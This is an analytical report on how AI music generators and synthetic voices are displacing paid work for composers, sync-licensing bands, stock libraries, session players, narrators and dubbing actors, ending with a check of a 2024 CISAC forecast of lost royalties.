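Surveys report the share of people who say they have lost work, but seldom what the client did instead. Individual cases can include that detail. A composer can describe the call in which an agency asked them to copy an AI-generated track, and a band can say when its licence income fell. But nearly every case comes from someone with a grievance, a lawsuit or a product to sell, and reporters don't write about studios where nothing has happened. Cases are therefore more useful for understanding how AI displaces work than for estimating how often it does.

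### Advertising music: the demo

An advertising agency that wanted music used to hire a music house, a small company of composers and producers who write for commercials. The former owner of one, writing for the advertising site Muse by Clios, puts the number at about 50 in the Netherlands and thousands worldwide. The agency would send a brief and a reference track, an existing recording whose feel it wanted. The composer wrote something close enough to please the client but different enough to avoid a copyright claim, sometimes with a musicologist's help. The former owner argues that song generators work the same way, with a prompt in place of the brief and training data in place of the reference track. If that is right, advertising clients were already buying imitations and would have to change little to use a song generator.

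*In a World of Cheap Music, What's Valuable?*, an article by the music house Antfood, describes how agencies used to buy music for commercials. Three companies bid for the job, the agency offered 5% to 10% of the music budget for demos, and several rounds of review then trimmed the rest. On a $20,000 budget, the demo money was $1,000 to $2,000, and a company that lost the bid earned nothing more. Sometimes somebody suggested a recording by Willie Nelson or the producer Kaytranada at the last minute, and the budget grew 10 to 15 times, to $200,000 or more. Antfood sells custom music, so it has reason to complain about both the haggling over anonymous music and the spending on famous recordings, but its account fits the idea that buyers will pay for a name.

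An advertising agency can now make the demo itself. In Udio's early days, someone at the music house Mophonics entered simplified versions of the past year's client briefs into the AI music generator. According to an article on the trade site LBB, this produced "a few decent idea fragments" that a composer could have used as a starting point.

Antony Partos, one of Australia's most awarded film composers, co-founded the Sydney studio Sonar Music. *Artful Dodger soundtrack composer asked to fix AI music* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that advertising companies have told him a client has approved an AI track and his studio needs to copy it for a television commercial. He won't name the companies but says the brands are big ones, including fast food outlets and streaming platforms.

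One reason clients pay a composer to remake a track they already have is ownership. According to PCAM, a British trade body for composers who write to commission, Suno's paid plans let customers use a track commercially, but the track is largely not copyrightable, so an advertiser might be unable to stop a rival from using the same tune. Another reason is legal risk, because a composer's contract usually includes a promise that the music is original, and the client can hold the composer responsible if someone makes a legal claim. In a remake, the composer makes that promise about a melody whose origins nobody knows. Partos calls the requests "unconscionable" because he thinks clients are asking composers to legitimise music built on illegal copying.

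In these jobs, the generator has taken over composing, which most people would call the creative part, and the composer is left with playing and recording. The agency has gone back to hiring a person, but for a smaller task, and Partos doesn't say how the fee compares.

Cornel Wilczek's experience gives the best evidence of which tasks AI automates first. Wilczek, vice-president of the Australian Guild of Screen Composers, scored the horror films *Talk To Me* and *Bring Her Back*. In 2025 he closed his Melbourne studio, Electric Dreams, and let seven staff go because advertising work had almost disappeared. Most of the calls he got that year came from people who wanted him to make AI-generated tracks sound more human. He now scores film and television on his own, with help from freelancers.

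Comparing two kinds of work by one composer removes some of the usual doubts, since his skill and reputation were the same in both. He lost the uncredited work and kept the credited work, as the claim predicts. But the advertising market was also weak, and Wilczek mentions budgets that shrank after the pandemic. He and Partos also spoke while a parliamentary committee was examining AI and copyright, which gave them a reason to describe the damage vividly. Wilczek sees generated music spreading into television and low-budget short films too, and fears that a generator could soon imitate his existing scores for a whole feature.

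### Advertising music: the finished spot

The remakes suggest that some large advertisers won't broadcast a generated track. Elsewhere, AI output seems to go straight into the finished work. *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production* (Bradley, 2026), an article in the trade publication Digiday, reports that large-scale AI production is becoming ordinary among advertisers just below the billion-dollar spenders. It covers creative production generally, so music is only part of it. Legal risk could explain the difference between these advertisers and Partos's clients, because a famous brand has more to lose from a claim or a scandal.

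In Singapore, the software company Wubble sells music directly to businesses. In an entry it wrote for the website of the country's media regulator, IMDA (2025), it offers royalty-free tracks in seconds for marketing videos, shops, games and training videos, "at a fraction of current costs". It lists Disney, Starbucks and HP among its clients, but doesn't say whether Starbucks uses Wubble for a national campaign or a staff training video, or only tried it once.

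Wubble, whose product makes only instrumentals and sound effects, avoids some of the legal risk by training its model on music it commissioned from artists (Fortune, 2026). Some musicians therefore earn money from Wubble, but they sell each training track only once, while the same track in a catalogue could have earned fees from many buyers.

The largest reported price cut also comes from Singapore. According to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026), some firms say project budgets have fallen by up to 60% as AI becomes more common in music and voice-overs. The 60% figure is a maximum, and it combines music with voice-over work.

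A studio also pays other people out of its budget, so the budget isn't all income. Suppose a studio responds to a hypothetical 60% budget cut by using AI to generate most of the parts it used to record.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's budget | $10,000 | $4,000 | −60% |
| Fees to players, singers and voice actors | $5,000 | $500 | −90% |
| Left for the studio | $5,000 | $3,500 | −30% |

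A reporter is likely to call the studio's owner, who loses 30%, rather than the performers, who lose 90% and may not know why. If the studio kept hiring the same performers at the same fees, it would lose $1,000 on every project and soon have to stop.

Clients in Singapore were cutting budgets for other reasons too. Adobe research from 2024 found that 28% of organisations there had already cut spending on marketing and customer experience, and 35% planned to within a year, according to CDP Institute's *Singapore firms lagging behind generative AI adoption*. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore studios band together to beat budget crunch for brands and agencies* describes a partnership between three film production companies that is partly a response to tighter budgets.

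Comparing music budgets with budgets for something AI does less well, such as filming on location, would help separate AI's effect from other causes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Singapore. If filming budgets had fallen by half over the same period, AI's effect on the worst-hit music budgets would be only 20%.

Agencies that specialise in AI content told CNA that demand had risen sharply over six months (*As generative AI ads flood Singapore market*, 2026). This gives some support to what the studios say, but both groups benefit from the story that AI is taking over, because it brings the agencies clients and gives the studios an explanation for their losses that isn't their own fault.

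### Sonic branding and the buyers who want a person

Sonic branding is the use of a recognisable sound or melody to identify a company, such as the few notes that play with a logo. People in the business say this work still needs humans. Kjems (2026) argues in *How audio branding is being affected by AI* that authenticity matters more than automation in sonic branding. The jingle writer Cary Reich treats AI as competition but thinks the better idea will win (Coats, 2026, *A Jingle Writer's Lessons For Memorable Radio In The AI Age*).

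Australian studios take a similar view in Campaign Brief's trade report *Sound+Music in 2026* (2026), which concludes that competent audio is becoming easier to make, while distinctive audio is becoming harder to make and therefore more valuable. Most of the people expressing this view sell distinctive audio, so they have a commercial interest in saying so.

Their view makes some economic sense. A company may play its sonic logo in every advertisement for ten years, so a slightly better one is worth a lot, and the composer's fee is tiny compared with the cost of the airtime. The company also needs to stop competitors from copying the logo. Trademark law can protect a sound even without copyright, but a company spending heavily on one melody would probably want both. Neither concern applies to generated background music for a two-week social media campaign.

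Still, a company commissions a sonic logo, a few seconds of music, only once in many years, and few composers could live on that. Most advertising work is the music around it, and the studios in Campaign Brief say that work is under pressure. Craig Conway of Final Sound describes shorter formats and "an obscene number of deliverables". If, for example, a studio used to deliver four versions of a track for $8,000 and now delivers twenty for $6,000, its pay per version drops from $2,000 to $300, though the second job may take little longer if software does the editing. Jennifer Taunton of Level Two says that clients have become more careful about cost but still want something distinctive and memorable.

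Some sellers are adjusting to this by making human music cheaper. Marketing-Interactive's *Made by ikigai unveils human-composed music catalogue amid AI music boom* describes Origami, a library of existing tracks that the company adapts to each client's film instead of composing from scratch. The client gets music by a person and can hear early on how it works with the pictures, but the composer sells an existing piece instead of getting a new commission. No sales figures have appeared, so the launch is evidence only of what the seller hopes clients want.

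Clients risk criticism when they use AI for work that the public expects to have feeling. One creative professional told Marketing-Interactive that work made with AI for Singapore's National Day lacked craft and a human story. A second creative agreed, and both objected more to what AI had replaced than to the technology itself. They were discussing AI content in general, so their comments are only indirect evidence about music.

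### Sync: the duo who are suing Suno

The best-known case of lost income in music is that of The American Dollar, the duo of John Emanuele and Richard Cupolo, who have made ambient and cinematic instrumental music since 2005. Their company, Poseidon Wave Media, sued Suno in New York on 12 May 2026. According to its *Complaint and Jury Demand for Damages for Copyright Infringement* (2026), licensing was the duo's largest source of income for almost 20 years, and that income has fallen by nearly 80% since Suno launched.

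Their former customers bought sync licences. Apple, Colgate and the cooler maker Yeti used their music in advertisements, Warner Brothers used it in a film, and broadcasters used it in programmes such as *CSI: Miami* and *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. The complaint describes the tracks as ideal for licensing because they have no lyrics. It also says that every placement advertised the track and brought in streams, so a lost licence loses them listeners too.

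The duo don't fit neatly into the distinction between routine work and headline roles. They are a named band with fans, and their tracks are in the top 1% on streaming services, according to the complaint. But a company licensing music to set the mood in a cooler advertisement wasn't paying for the band's name, and that is the kind of work they have lost, if the complaint is right.

The evidence that Suno caused the loss is weak so far. The complaint doesn't include yearly income, a list of clients who left or a comparison with similar musicians. It describes the licensing revenue as "nearly eliminated" in one paragraph and down by nearly 80% in another, which would leave just over a fifth of it.

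The dates also make it unlikely that television producers and national advertisers dropped a band for Suno when the fall began. The complaint says the fall clearly began with Suno's public launch, and it dates the first test version, which people used through the chat service Discord, to July 2023. But it also quotes Suno's description of version 3, from March 2024, eight months later, as the company's first model to make "radio-quality music".

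In July 2023, Hollywood's actors also joined its writers on strike, which stopped much American production and reduced demand for licensed music. Some of the programmes in the complaint had ended long before (*CSI: Miami* finished in 2012), so the duo's television work may already have been shrinking. A comparison with the sync income of bands who sing would help separate the effect of the strike from that of AI, since the strike hurt those bands too but Suno's early versions were a poorer substitute for a known song.

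The complaint does show that a buyer could have used Suno to replace the duo's music. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that Emanuele subscribed to Suno in September 2024 and asked for songs that sounded like particular American Dollar tracks. When he named "Age of Wonder", he got a track called "Echoes of Wonder", which the duo allege has the same rhythmic structure and use of delay. They use these outputs as evidence that Suno trained on their recordings, and don't currently allege that the outputs themselves infringe. They also don't allege that any former client typed such a prompt.

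The duo has a large financial interest in the result. They ask for up to $150,000 per work, which would come to $24.6 million if a court counted each of their 164 copyright registrations as one work. In October they sued again over the same 236 recordings. PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026) describes the case against the company behind the FLUX video models, which have generated video with sound since July. According to the complaint, 34 prompts for a video with a song like one of the duo's tracks each produced a result that closely resembled the original.

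The duo were already reporting their loss in May, before FLUX added its new feature, so the feature can't explain it. It matters for future work, though, because a marketing manager whose generated video comes with a soundtrack never has to look for music. Sync agents and stock libraries would not learn that the job had existed.

Complete Music Update's *Suno sued again* (2026) describes a general consensus that AI is a bigger short-term threat to makers of instrumental music for film and television, such as the duo, than to other musicians. According to the article, this matters in court because Suno's fair use defence depends partly on whether its product harms the market for the works it copied. The major labels argue that it does, but Universal also tells investors that AI music gets little traction on streaming services. A band that lives on sync licences can argue market harm without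 that contradiction.

AI companies reply that harm is legally relevant only if it comes from a track that copies a particular recording and competes with it, not from large numbers of new instrumentals in the same genre. If the court decides that this wider harm is relevant, the duo will probably have to produce their accounts. Those would be more useful than anything now public, because yearly income by client could show whether the fall started in 2012, 2023 or 2024.

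### Stock music: free soundtracks and silent libraries

Many of the videos that use stock music end up on YouTube, which began offering generated music itself in May 2026, according to *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026). The post is on the blog of a company that sells AI music videos.

YouTube's Content ID system checks videos for copyrighted recordings, and a recording's owner can block a video that uses it or claim the money the video earns. Video makers who received a claim could mute the sound, delete the video or swap the music. YouTube's "Replace Song" page now also has a "Create" button that generates four royalty-free instrumentals, and using one removes the claim. At launch, only American users on desktop computers had the button, but YouTube planned to offer it worldwide and on phones.

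The blog post suggests that the tool threatens production music companies such as Epidemic Sound, because YouTube would be giving away what they sell. The effect is less direct for claimed videos. These already use a commercial recording, so when the music is replaced, the owner of that recording loses money, and the owner may be a star or a star's label. YouTube had also offered creators a library of free tracks for years, and stock catalogues survived it.

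Composers could lose income if creators start using the generator before they publish, instead of paying for a subscription. There is no public evidence yet on how many have done so. The Berklee survey found that social platforms had already overtaken music libraries as a source of music for videos, so any fall in sales would probably have more than one cause.

Live broadcasters can also avoid paying for music by removing it. The newsletter AI Musicpreneur reports that AudioShake has released software that removes copyrighted music from live broadcasts but keeps the commentary and crowd noise, and that the broadcaster BET, NFL Films and major American film studios already use AudioShake's technology. A sports producer who can remove a song playing in the stadium does not need to license it. Probably few producers would have paid for a license before, though, and many would have cut the clip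 instead.

Stock libraries hold records that could settle much of this, such as monthly downloads, cancelled subscriptions and payments to each composer, but they have published very little of it. In a typical public statement, Lefroy Verghese, vice-president for Asia and the Pacific at Audio Network, a large production music library, told Campaign Brief that AI was driving rapid change and that human originality was becoming more valuable. This doesn't show whether the library's sales are rising or falling. No major library seems to have disclosed how much of its revenue comes from generated tracks, or how much its payments to composers have changed since 2023, although forecasters expect these companies to lose heavily.

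The closest measurement is still the study of a stock image marketplace, where sales of pictures made without AI fell by more than a quarter. Sales of stock music may well have fallen too. The 80% drop claimed by the band The American Dollar is far larger, but it is one band's figure in a lawsuit, and the average across a catalogue would include composers who lost little.

### Samples and session parts

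Producers used to buy drum loops from sample libraries, but generators now run inside their own music software. AI Musicpreneur describes one that makes loops of eight separate parts for trap, hip hop and R&B. Customers get ten free credits and can then buy ten for $10, so a loop costs a dollar if each export uses one credit.

The same product has an "Expand" button that turns a loop into a song of two or three minutes. This also automates part of the arranging, which producers normally do themselves.

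Other companies present these tools as an aid to beginners. BandLab, an online music studio with more than 100 million registered users, has a free generator of musical ideas called SongStarter. BandLab's chief executive, Kuok Meng Ru, says that people who begin a song with it are 80% more likely to finish, according to SUTD's *Singapore music-makers like Yung Raja and Jack Neo in tune with AI*. But the people who choose to use SongStarter may be more determined to finish anyway. The figure also doesn't show whether they would otherwise have bought samples, though most hobbyists on a free service probably wouldn't have.

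Legal risk has been one obstacle to using generated samples in paid work. In 2024, a supplier of advertising music wrote on LBB that generated music was not legally safe for any professional production, and advised clients to forbid composers from using generated samples. Composers under such a ban still have to buy or record sounds that people made. The supplier expected legally safe tools to arrive before long. Several generator companies have since signed licences with rights holders, so some clients may have relaxed these rules.

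Session players and demo singers face a similar change. Brendan Woithe, who runs Klang Studios in Australia, said in an earlier edition of Campaign Brief's report that AI was already present in temporary voices and in models of instruments. An instrument model lets a producer play a part on a keyboard and hear something like a violin or a trumpet. Sampled instruments have done this for decades, so a producer who switches from samples to a model hasn't necessarily stopped hiring anybody.

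AI is more plausibly replacing paid work on demos. *The AI Music Vibe Shift Is Real in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026) relays a Hollywood Reporter article about songwriters in Nashville, Los Angeles and New York who put their lyrics into AI platforms and get a produced demo within minutes. Some of them had publicly signed letters against Suno. Producers reportedly use such demos to pitch songs to top artists, sometimes successfully. Before, the songwriter might have paid a singer and a few players for the demo, or recorded a rough version alone. The star who takes the song still sings on the release, so any loss of work falls on the people who made demos.

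As in advertising, the generated version helps to sell an idea. Like the advertising cases, this account doesn't show how common the practice is, and it is second-hand, from a blog that promotes AI tools. The songwriters' secrecy would make the practice hard to count, since someone who signed a letter against Suno is unlikely to report using it.

There is little evidence of lost income from samples and session parts. Surveys show that some producers use AI to generate backing tracks or save money on sessions, but no sample library, loop maker or group of session players seems to have published its earnings from before and after AI music generators arrived. The American musicians' union's suit against Universal and Warner, which Planet Money describes, concerns payment for recordings its members have already made, so it doesn't show whether new bookings have fallen.

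## Case reports from voice work: temporary recordings, narration, dubbing and games

Synthetic voices seem to have spread furthest in recordings that only the production team hears and in plain corporate narration, and least in acting, with audiobooks and dubbing in between. Advertising agencies, audiobook publishers and game studios can all buy much the same voices, so these differences should come mostly from the jobs themselves. As with the music cases, most of the accounts come from interested parties, here people who represent actors or run studios that use AI.

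### Temporary recordings

Scratch tracks are temporary recordings that the audience never hears, so a flat performance does little harm. In *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI*, Matt O'Brien (2024) of the Associated Press reported that some game studios were using AI for "vocal scratch" recordings, but most big studios were not yet using AI voices noticeably in finished games.

Embark Studios, which makes the online shooter *Arc Raiders*, still uses AI voices to test lines before recording actors. Its chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, says the team can try 15 different lines this way and then knows what to record, according to PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says 'a real professional actor is better than AI'*. He says this doesn't replace actors, but it could still cost them money. If an actor used to record all 15 versions and now records only the three the studio keeps, she spends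 less time in the booth, and Embark pays its actors for booth time, as Söderlund said in an interview quoted by KitGuru. If a designer used to read the test lines aloud instead, the actor loses no pay.

The evidence for advertising is thinner, since no agency seems to have described whom it used to pay for the voice on a storyboard.

### Corporate narration and e-learning

Tim Friedlander, president of the American voice actors' association NAVA, expects AI to take over "very entry level parts of this industry". His examples are compliance training, onboarding videos and instructional content (Fox, 2026, *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*). He thinks work that depends on emotion, such as animation and games, will be much harder for AI to replace.

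Corporate narration suits AI because it is long, uniform and often needs updating. A company with 40 ten-minute training modules, for example, might spend an hour choosing a synthetic voice and setting how it pronounces product names, then use that voice for nearly seven hours of audio. If a regulation changes one sentence in every module, an employee can type 40 new sentences instead of booking a narrator to re-record them.

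Friedlander's list closely matches the jobs named by the British union Equity and the Australian voice actors' association, but all three sources represent voice actors. No large employer or course maker seems to have published how many narrators it hired before and after it started using synthetic voices. Narration for internal company material, such as safety videos, is probably the work AI has taken over most, and it is also the hardest to document because people outside the company don't hear it.

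Friedlander also says that clients are "not accepting" the technology and are looking for people. That is hard to reconcile with his association's survey, in which about a fifth of respondents reported losing work to a synthetic voice. He may be thinking of different clients, or encouraging his members.

### Audiobooks

Audiobooks are as long as a set of training modules, but listeners choose and pay for them. AI-narrated titles made up 0.03% of American audiobook sales in 2025, according to *U.S. Audiobook Sales Grew 9% in 2025, to $2.43 Billion* (Nawotka, 2026). If that share refers to revenue, it comes to about $730,000. Only 16% of listeners had heard an AI-voiced title, and the share willing to try one fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026.

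Publishers are using AI more, though with reservations, according to a Frankfurt Book Fair white paper described in *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026). Only about one book in 40 has an audio edition (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI narration*), so a publisher can make many synthetic audiobooks without taking a job from anyone.

An invented example shows where narrators would start to lose work. A publisher earns $5 on each copy sold. A narrator costs $2,400 for a ten-hour book, and a synthetic version costs $200 to make and check. Suppose 61% of buyers would accept the synthetic voice, a figure borrowed from the share of listeners willing to try one.

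| Copies a human-narrated edition would sell | Profit with a narrator | Profit with a synthetic voice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −$900 | $715 | Synthetic edition, no job lost |
| 800 | $1,600 | $2,240 | Synthetic edition, narrator loses the job |
| 2,000 | $7,600 | $5,900 | Narrator keeps the job |

Narrators lose the books that would have sold between 480 and about 1,130 copies. If 70% of buyers accepted the voice, the upper limit would rise to about 1,470, so listeners' growing reluctance lets narrators keep some modest sellers. They keep the bestsellers in either case, which fits the claim about headline roles.

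American publishers reported more than 750,000 active audiobook titles in 2025, about 225,000 more than the year before. Some of the new titles may be AI editions that hardly anyone buys, much like AI-generated music on Deezer.

Listeners' reluctance might not last. *Can AI audiobooks narrate better than humans?* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a study in which people rated AI-narrated audiobooks as more engaging and of higher quality than human-narrated ones. However, rating a recording in a study is different from choosing a narrator for a ten-hour audiobook.

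Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, also uses synthetic voices for new products. In November 2026 it launched AI-voiced overviews of selected American audiobooks, which it builds from reviews, synopses and other data about the book (Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews*, 2026). Few narrators can have earned much from reading summaries of reviews, so they probably displace almost nobody.

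### Automatic dubbing on YouTube and Amazon

According to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026), automatic dubbing software transcribes the speech, translates it, generates a new voice and mixes that voice with the original background sound. The translation has to fit the time the speaker took. If a two-second English line takes three seconds in German, the software has to find a shorter wording or play the speech one and a half times as fast. A human dubbing team rewrites the line until it fits the scene.

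YouTube opened automatic dubbing to everyone in February 2026, and the feature now covers 27 languages. It is on by default for eligible creators, and Rijo puts its audience at six million viewers a day. AI dubbing therefore reaches a much larger audience than AI audiobook narration.

Most videos that YouTube dubs automatically never had a dubbing actor, because studio dubbing is too expensive for somebody who uploads every week. Some displacement is still likely, since channels that would have paid for human recordings can now get synthetic ones for free. In an earlier two-year YouTube pilot, creators used tracks recorded by people, and the chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled its views. YouTube doesn't automatically dub videos longer than two hours, so long films are excluded.

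Amazon met much more resistance over AI dubbing of professional drama. In May 2024, Spanish-speaking actors alleged that Prime Video had used AI voices on Korean dramas, and they criticised the sound quality (OECD's *Amazon Prime Video Accused of AI-Generated Voice Dubbing*, 2024). In March 2025, Amazon announced that it would use AI to dub titles "that would not have been dubbed otherwise", according to *Prime Video pulls eerily emotionless AI-generated anime dubs after complaints*.

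In late November 2025, viewers noticed English dubs marked "AI beta" on Amazon's streams of the anime series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*. Voice actors and fans complained, and Amazon removed all three dubs within days. It also removed most of the Latin American Spanish versions but kept the one for *Vinland Saga* (Hodgkins, *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*).

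*No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub by human actors from 2017, so it didn't meet Amazon's condition. The Japanese publisher Kadokawa said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form". The film's American distributor, Sentai Filmworks, hadn't known about the AI dub in advance.

Amazon's removal of the AI dubs created no work for voice actors. *Banana Fish* had streamed with English subtitles since 2018, and its viewers went back to reading them. The voice actor Daman Mills objected that anime "already pays talent very little", so hiring people would have cost Amazon little (Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule*). If he is right, Amazon saved so little on each series that a moderate loss of goodwill was enough to outweigh the saving.

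### The German dispute with Netflix

German viewers are used to dubbed television, and the same actor often voices a foreign star for years. In June 2025, Netflix agreed with the actors' union BFFS that it needs an actor's explicit written consent to use an AI replica of their voice. The union chose not to set a rate of pay for AI uses because it had nothing to base one on and didn't want to lock in a bad one. According to the voice actors' association VDS, Netflix changed its contracts in January 2026 to let it train AI on actors' recordings.

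Many actors refused to sign. The VDS told Reuters that Netflix had written to the actors to say they had misunderstood its intentions and that it would show its programmes with German subtitles if the boycott continued (Reuters, 2026, *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns*). In September, the VDS asked the German competition authority to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position (Hesse, 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). The dubbing actor Matti Klemm plans to sue Netflix over AI training (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen*).

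Netflix has replaced the regular German voice actors in the series *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute, Peters (2026) reports in *Netflix schafft sich ab*. Several well-known actors who refused the contract have lost roles, and some programmes have appeared without a German soundtrack, according to the Taiwanese news report *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026).

These dubbing actors lost work over a clause on AI training, but people rather than AI now speak their parts. Their replacement is still evidence against the idea that a known voice is safe, because Netflix chose to lose voices its viewers recognised rather than drop the clause. A regular dubbing voice has a following, but viewers mainly come for the actor on screen, so dubbing a lead is a weaker kind of headline role.

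### Characters in games, and voices for brands

Embark's *Arc Raiders* gives the clearest comparison of tasks within voice work because it used both recorded and synthetic speech. Players can "ping" an object, and their character then says what it is. If an update adds 30 items and eight character voices need four ways of naming each one, that makes 960 new lines, none of which needs much acting. The audio director, Bence Pajor, says it isn't feasible to call the actors in for every change (GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges “Really Fair Criticism”*, 2026). Embark therefore pays some actors for a licence to generate lines in their voices, mostly for pings.

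After the launch, Embark re-recorded some of the other AI lines with actors. Söderlund told an interviewer that "there is a quality difference" and that a professional actor is better. By then the game was a hit, so a better performance was worth more to the studio than it had been during development, and players were complaining about the AI voices. Embark didn't abandon the technology, and it hasn't said how many lines it re-recorded or how many remain synthetic.

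A game with a large cast doesn't necessarily need AI voices. Playground Games hired around 100 actors to voice more than 1,000 minor characters in *Fable* without generative AI (GamingBolt's *Fable Studio Did Not Use Generative AI to Voice its NPCs*). The actor Zeke Alton told O'Brien that paying an actor for every character on thousands of planets becomes unreasonable "at a point". For a studio with enough money, that point is evidently above 1,000 characters. Alton would also welcome AI for battle grunts and shouts, which strain an actor's voice.

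Jacek Rozenek, the Polish voice of Geralt in the *Witcher* games, kept the lead role after a stroke and agreed to let the developer use AI to make his new lines sound like his earlier voice (VGC's *The Witcher 3 expansion uses AI to adjust Geralt’s Polish voiceover*, 2026). This is augmentation because the software changes the sound of his own performance.

Acting is hard to automate partly because actors have to take direction. A director may ask for a line again, angrier but quieter, because the character is hiding behind a door. An actor understands that at once, while someone using a voice generator has to produce several versions and listen to each. The first version is usually good enough for a ping, the short callout a game plays when a player marks a place or object.

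The evidence on music and sound effects for games is mostly anonymous. *‘I can’t be friends with the machine’* (Whiting, 2025) describes interviews with people in the Australian games industry. One said they would happily use software trained on their own music, while another feared "the fast fashion of art". Over half said automation leaves them more time for creative work. The interviews illustrate how game workers feel about AI, but they don't measure how many commissions composers have lost.

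Named examples of advertising campaigns that use synthetic voices are hard to find. Friedlander says that consumers who learn a voice is AI-generated distrust the brand, which would give big advertisers a reason to avoid synthetic voices. But the Australian association says AI is already taking work from campaigns for large brands. Both claims can be true if most listeners never learn that the voices are AI-generated.

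People use AI to clone the voices of famous voice actors, as they do with famous singers. Kenjiro Tsuda, who stars in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, took TikTok to court over videos that he says use an AI clone of his voice (The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning*, 2026). The people who post such videos probably wouldn't have hired Tsuda, so it is clearer that he has lost control of his voice than that he has lost work.

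### Selling a copy of a voice

Some actors earn money by helping to make AI voices that could replace them. Andy Magee, a former brewery manager, made several for the company Replica Studios. For each character he recorded about 7,000 words in each of several moods, or several hours of speech. He told O'Brien that the work led to other opportunities, including a conventional role in the game *Godsworn*. Making AI voices served as a first job for a beginner, much like the regional radio work on which Australian actors say they trained.

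SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film, television and voice performers, has approved some of these businesses. Its January 2024 agreement with Replica lets performers refuse perpetual use of their voices. It also recognised Ethovox, a company owned and managed by voice actors that is building a general voice model. SAG-AFTRA told its members that Ethovox had accepted the union's terms on informed consent, pay and control.

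There seem to be no public figures on how much actors earn from voice licences, but arithmetic suggests the income will rarely replace their fees. Suppose a narrator earns $300 for a corporate job, while a platform sells a synthetic version for $10 and pays her 20%, or $2. Her clone would have to do 150 jobs to replace one of hers. A popular voice might manage that, since it can serve thousands of clients at once.

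The profession as a whole can't make up the lost income unless demand grows enormously. If cheap narration led clients to order five times as many recordings and voice clones did all of them, narrators would together receive $10 for every $300 they used to earn. Embark's actors do better because they collect a licence fee on top of their pay for recording sessions.

### Whom the union terms protect

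Critics could argue that these agreements mostly help headline performers, while non-union actors do most of the routine work. The American union's rules give this argument some support. SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* lists film, television, commercials and video games as fields where members may not work without a union contract, but it doesn't list telephone menus or compliance courses. The contract that followed the game actors' strike of 2024 and 2025 requires consent and disclosure when a studio uses a digital replica, but that doesn't help a narrator of safety videos.

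The same notice forbids members to license their voices for AI audiobooks to any company without a union agreement, under threat of discipline. Because the ban binds only members, such a company can still clone a non-member's voice and sell it in competition with all narrators.

Consent rules also protect the value of a particular person's voice. A studio that wants Geralt to keep his familiar voice needs Rozenek's permission. But a company making an onboarding video will accept any clear and pleasant voice, so a narrator who refuses to be cloned loses the client to a clone of someone else's voice, even if she belongs to a union.

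The argument holds up less well in Germany, in a field that a union agreement does cover. In November 2026, Netflix and BFFS agreed to raise the yearly pool for follow-up payments on successful programmes from €475,000 to €750,000, starting in 2027. The money goes to the 15 most successful series, which get 82.5% of it, and the 15 most successful films. The top series would receive about €71,000, shared among its whole German cast (Schock, 2026, *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*). With a cast of 60 and equal shares, that is less than €1,200 each. A leading voice in a series outside the top 15 gets nothing from the pool, even though minor voices in a hit do.

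Well-known German voice actors also disagree about the union's agreement. Marcus Off, who has dubbed Johnny Depp, supports it (heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*), while others have given up roles to avoid the contract. So whether a union covers an actor's field matters more than how famous the actor is.

Consent also means less when actors lose the job by refusing, as the replaced voice actors in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* did. In June 2026, more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter against AI clauses in contracts for child voice actors (Knapp, 2026, *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*). A child's voice changes within a few years, so the producers of a long-running cartoon have to recast the role. If they owned a copy of the first child's voice, they could keep using it instead of auditioning other children.

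## Forecasts of lost income and jobs, compared with 2026

In 2024, one forecast estimated that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028, and another that it would disrupt 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026. Organisations that represent creators paid for both forecasts. Enough time has passed to check parts of each.

### From market share to lost income

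The 24% figure comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consultancy PMP Strategy wrote for CISAC, the international umbrella body of collecting societies.

PMP Strategy started its forecast with buyers and estimated that fully AI-generated tracks would take 20% of the revenue of ordinary streaming services in 2028 and 57% of the revenue of music libraries, which it rounded to 60%. It expected AI to do well in streaming because 41 of Spotify's 100 most followed playlists were for moods or activities, such as "Morning Coffee", and people hardly pay attention to those playlists. It expected library customers to switch to AI to cut costs.

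It then used these market shares to help set a "cannibalisation rate" for each kind of royalty, meaning the share of human creators' income that AI music would take. The loss is that rate multiplied by what the societies would have collected in 2028 without AI:

| Royalties from | Collected in 2023 | 2028 without AI | Share lost to AI | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | €4.5bn | €6.9bn | 30% | €2.0bn |
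| Television and radio | €3.4bn | €3.5bn | 22% | €0.7bn |
| Concerts and background music | €3.1bn | €4.2bn | 21% | €0.8bn |
| CDs and video | €0.4bn | €0.4bn | 21% | €0.1bn |
| Other | €0.3bn | €0.7bn | almost none | almost none |
| Total | €11.8bn | €15.8bn | 24% | €3.8bn |

(Rounding explains why the columns don't add up exactly.)

The 24% is measured against what creators would otherwise receive in 2028, not against today's income. If the forecast came true, they would receive about €12.0 billion that year, slightly more than in 2023, but they would miss out on growth of about a third, and inflation would leave them worse off.

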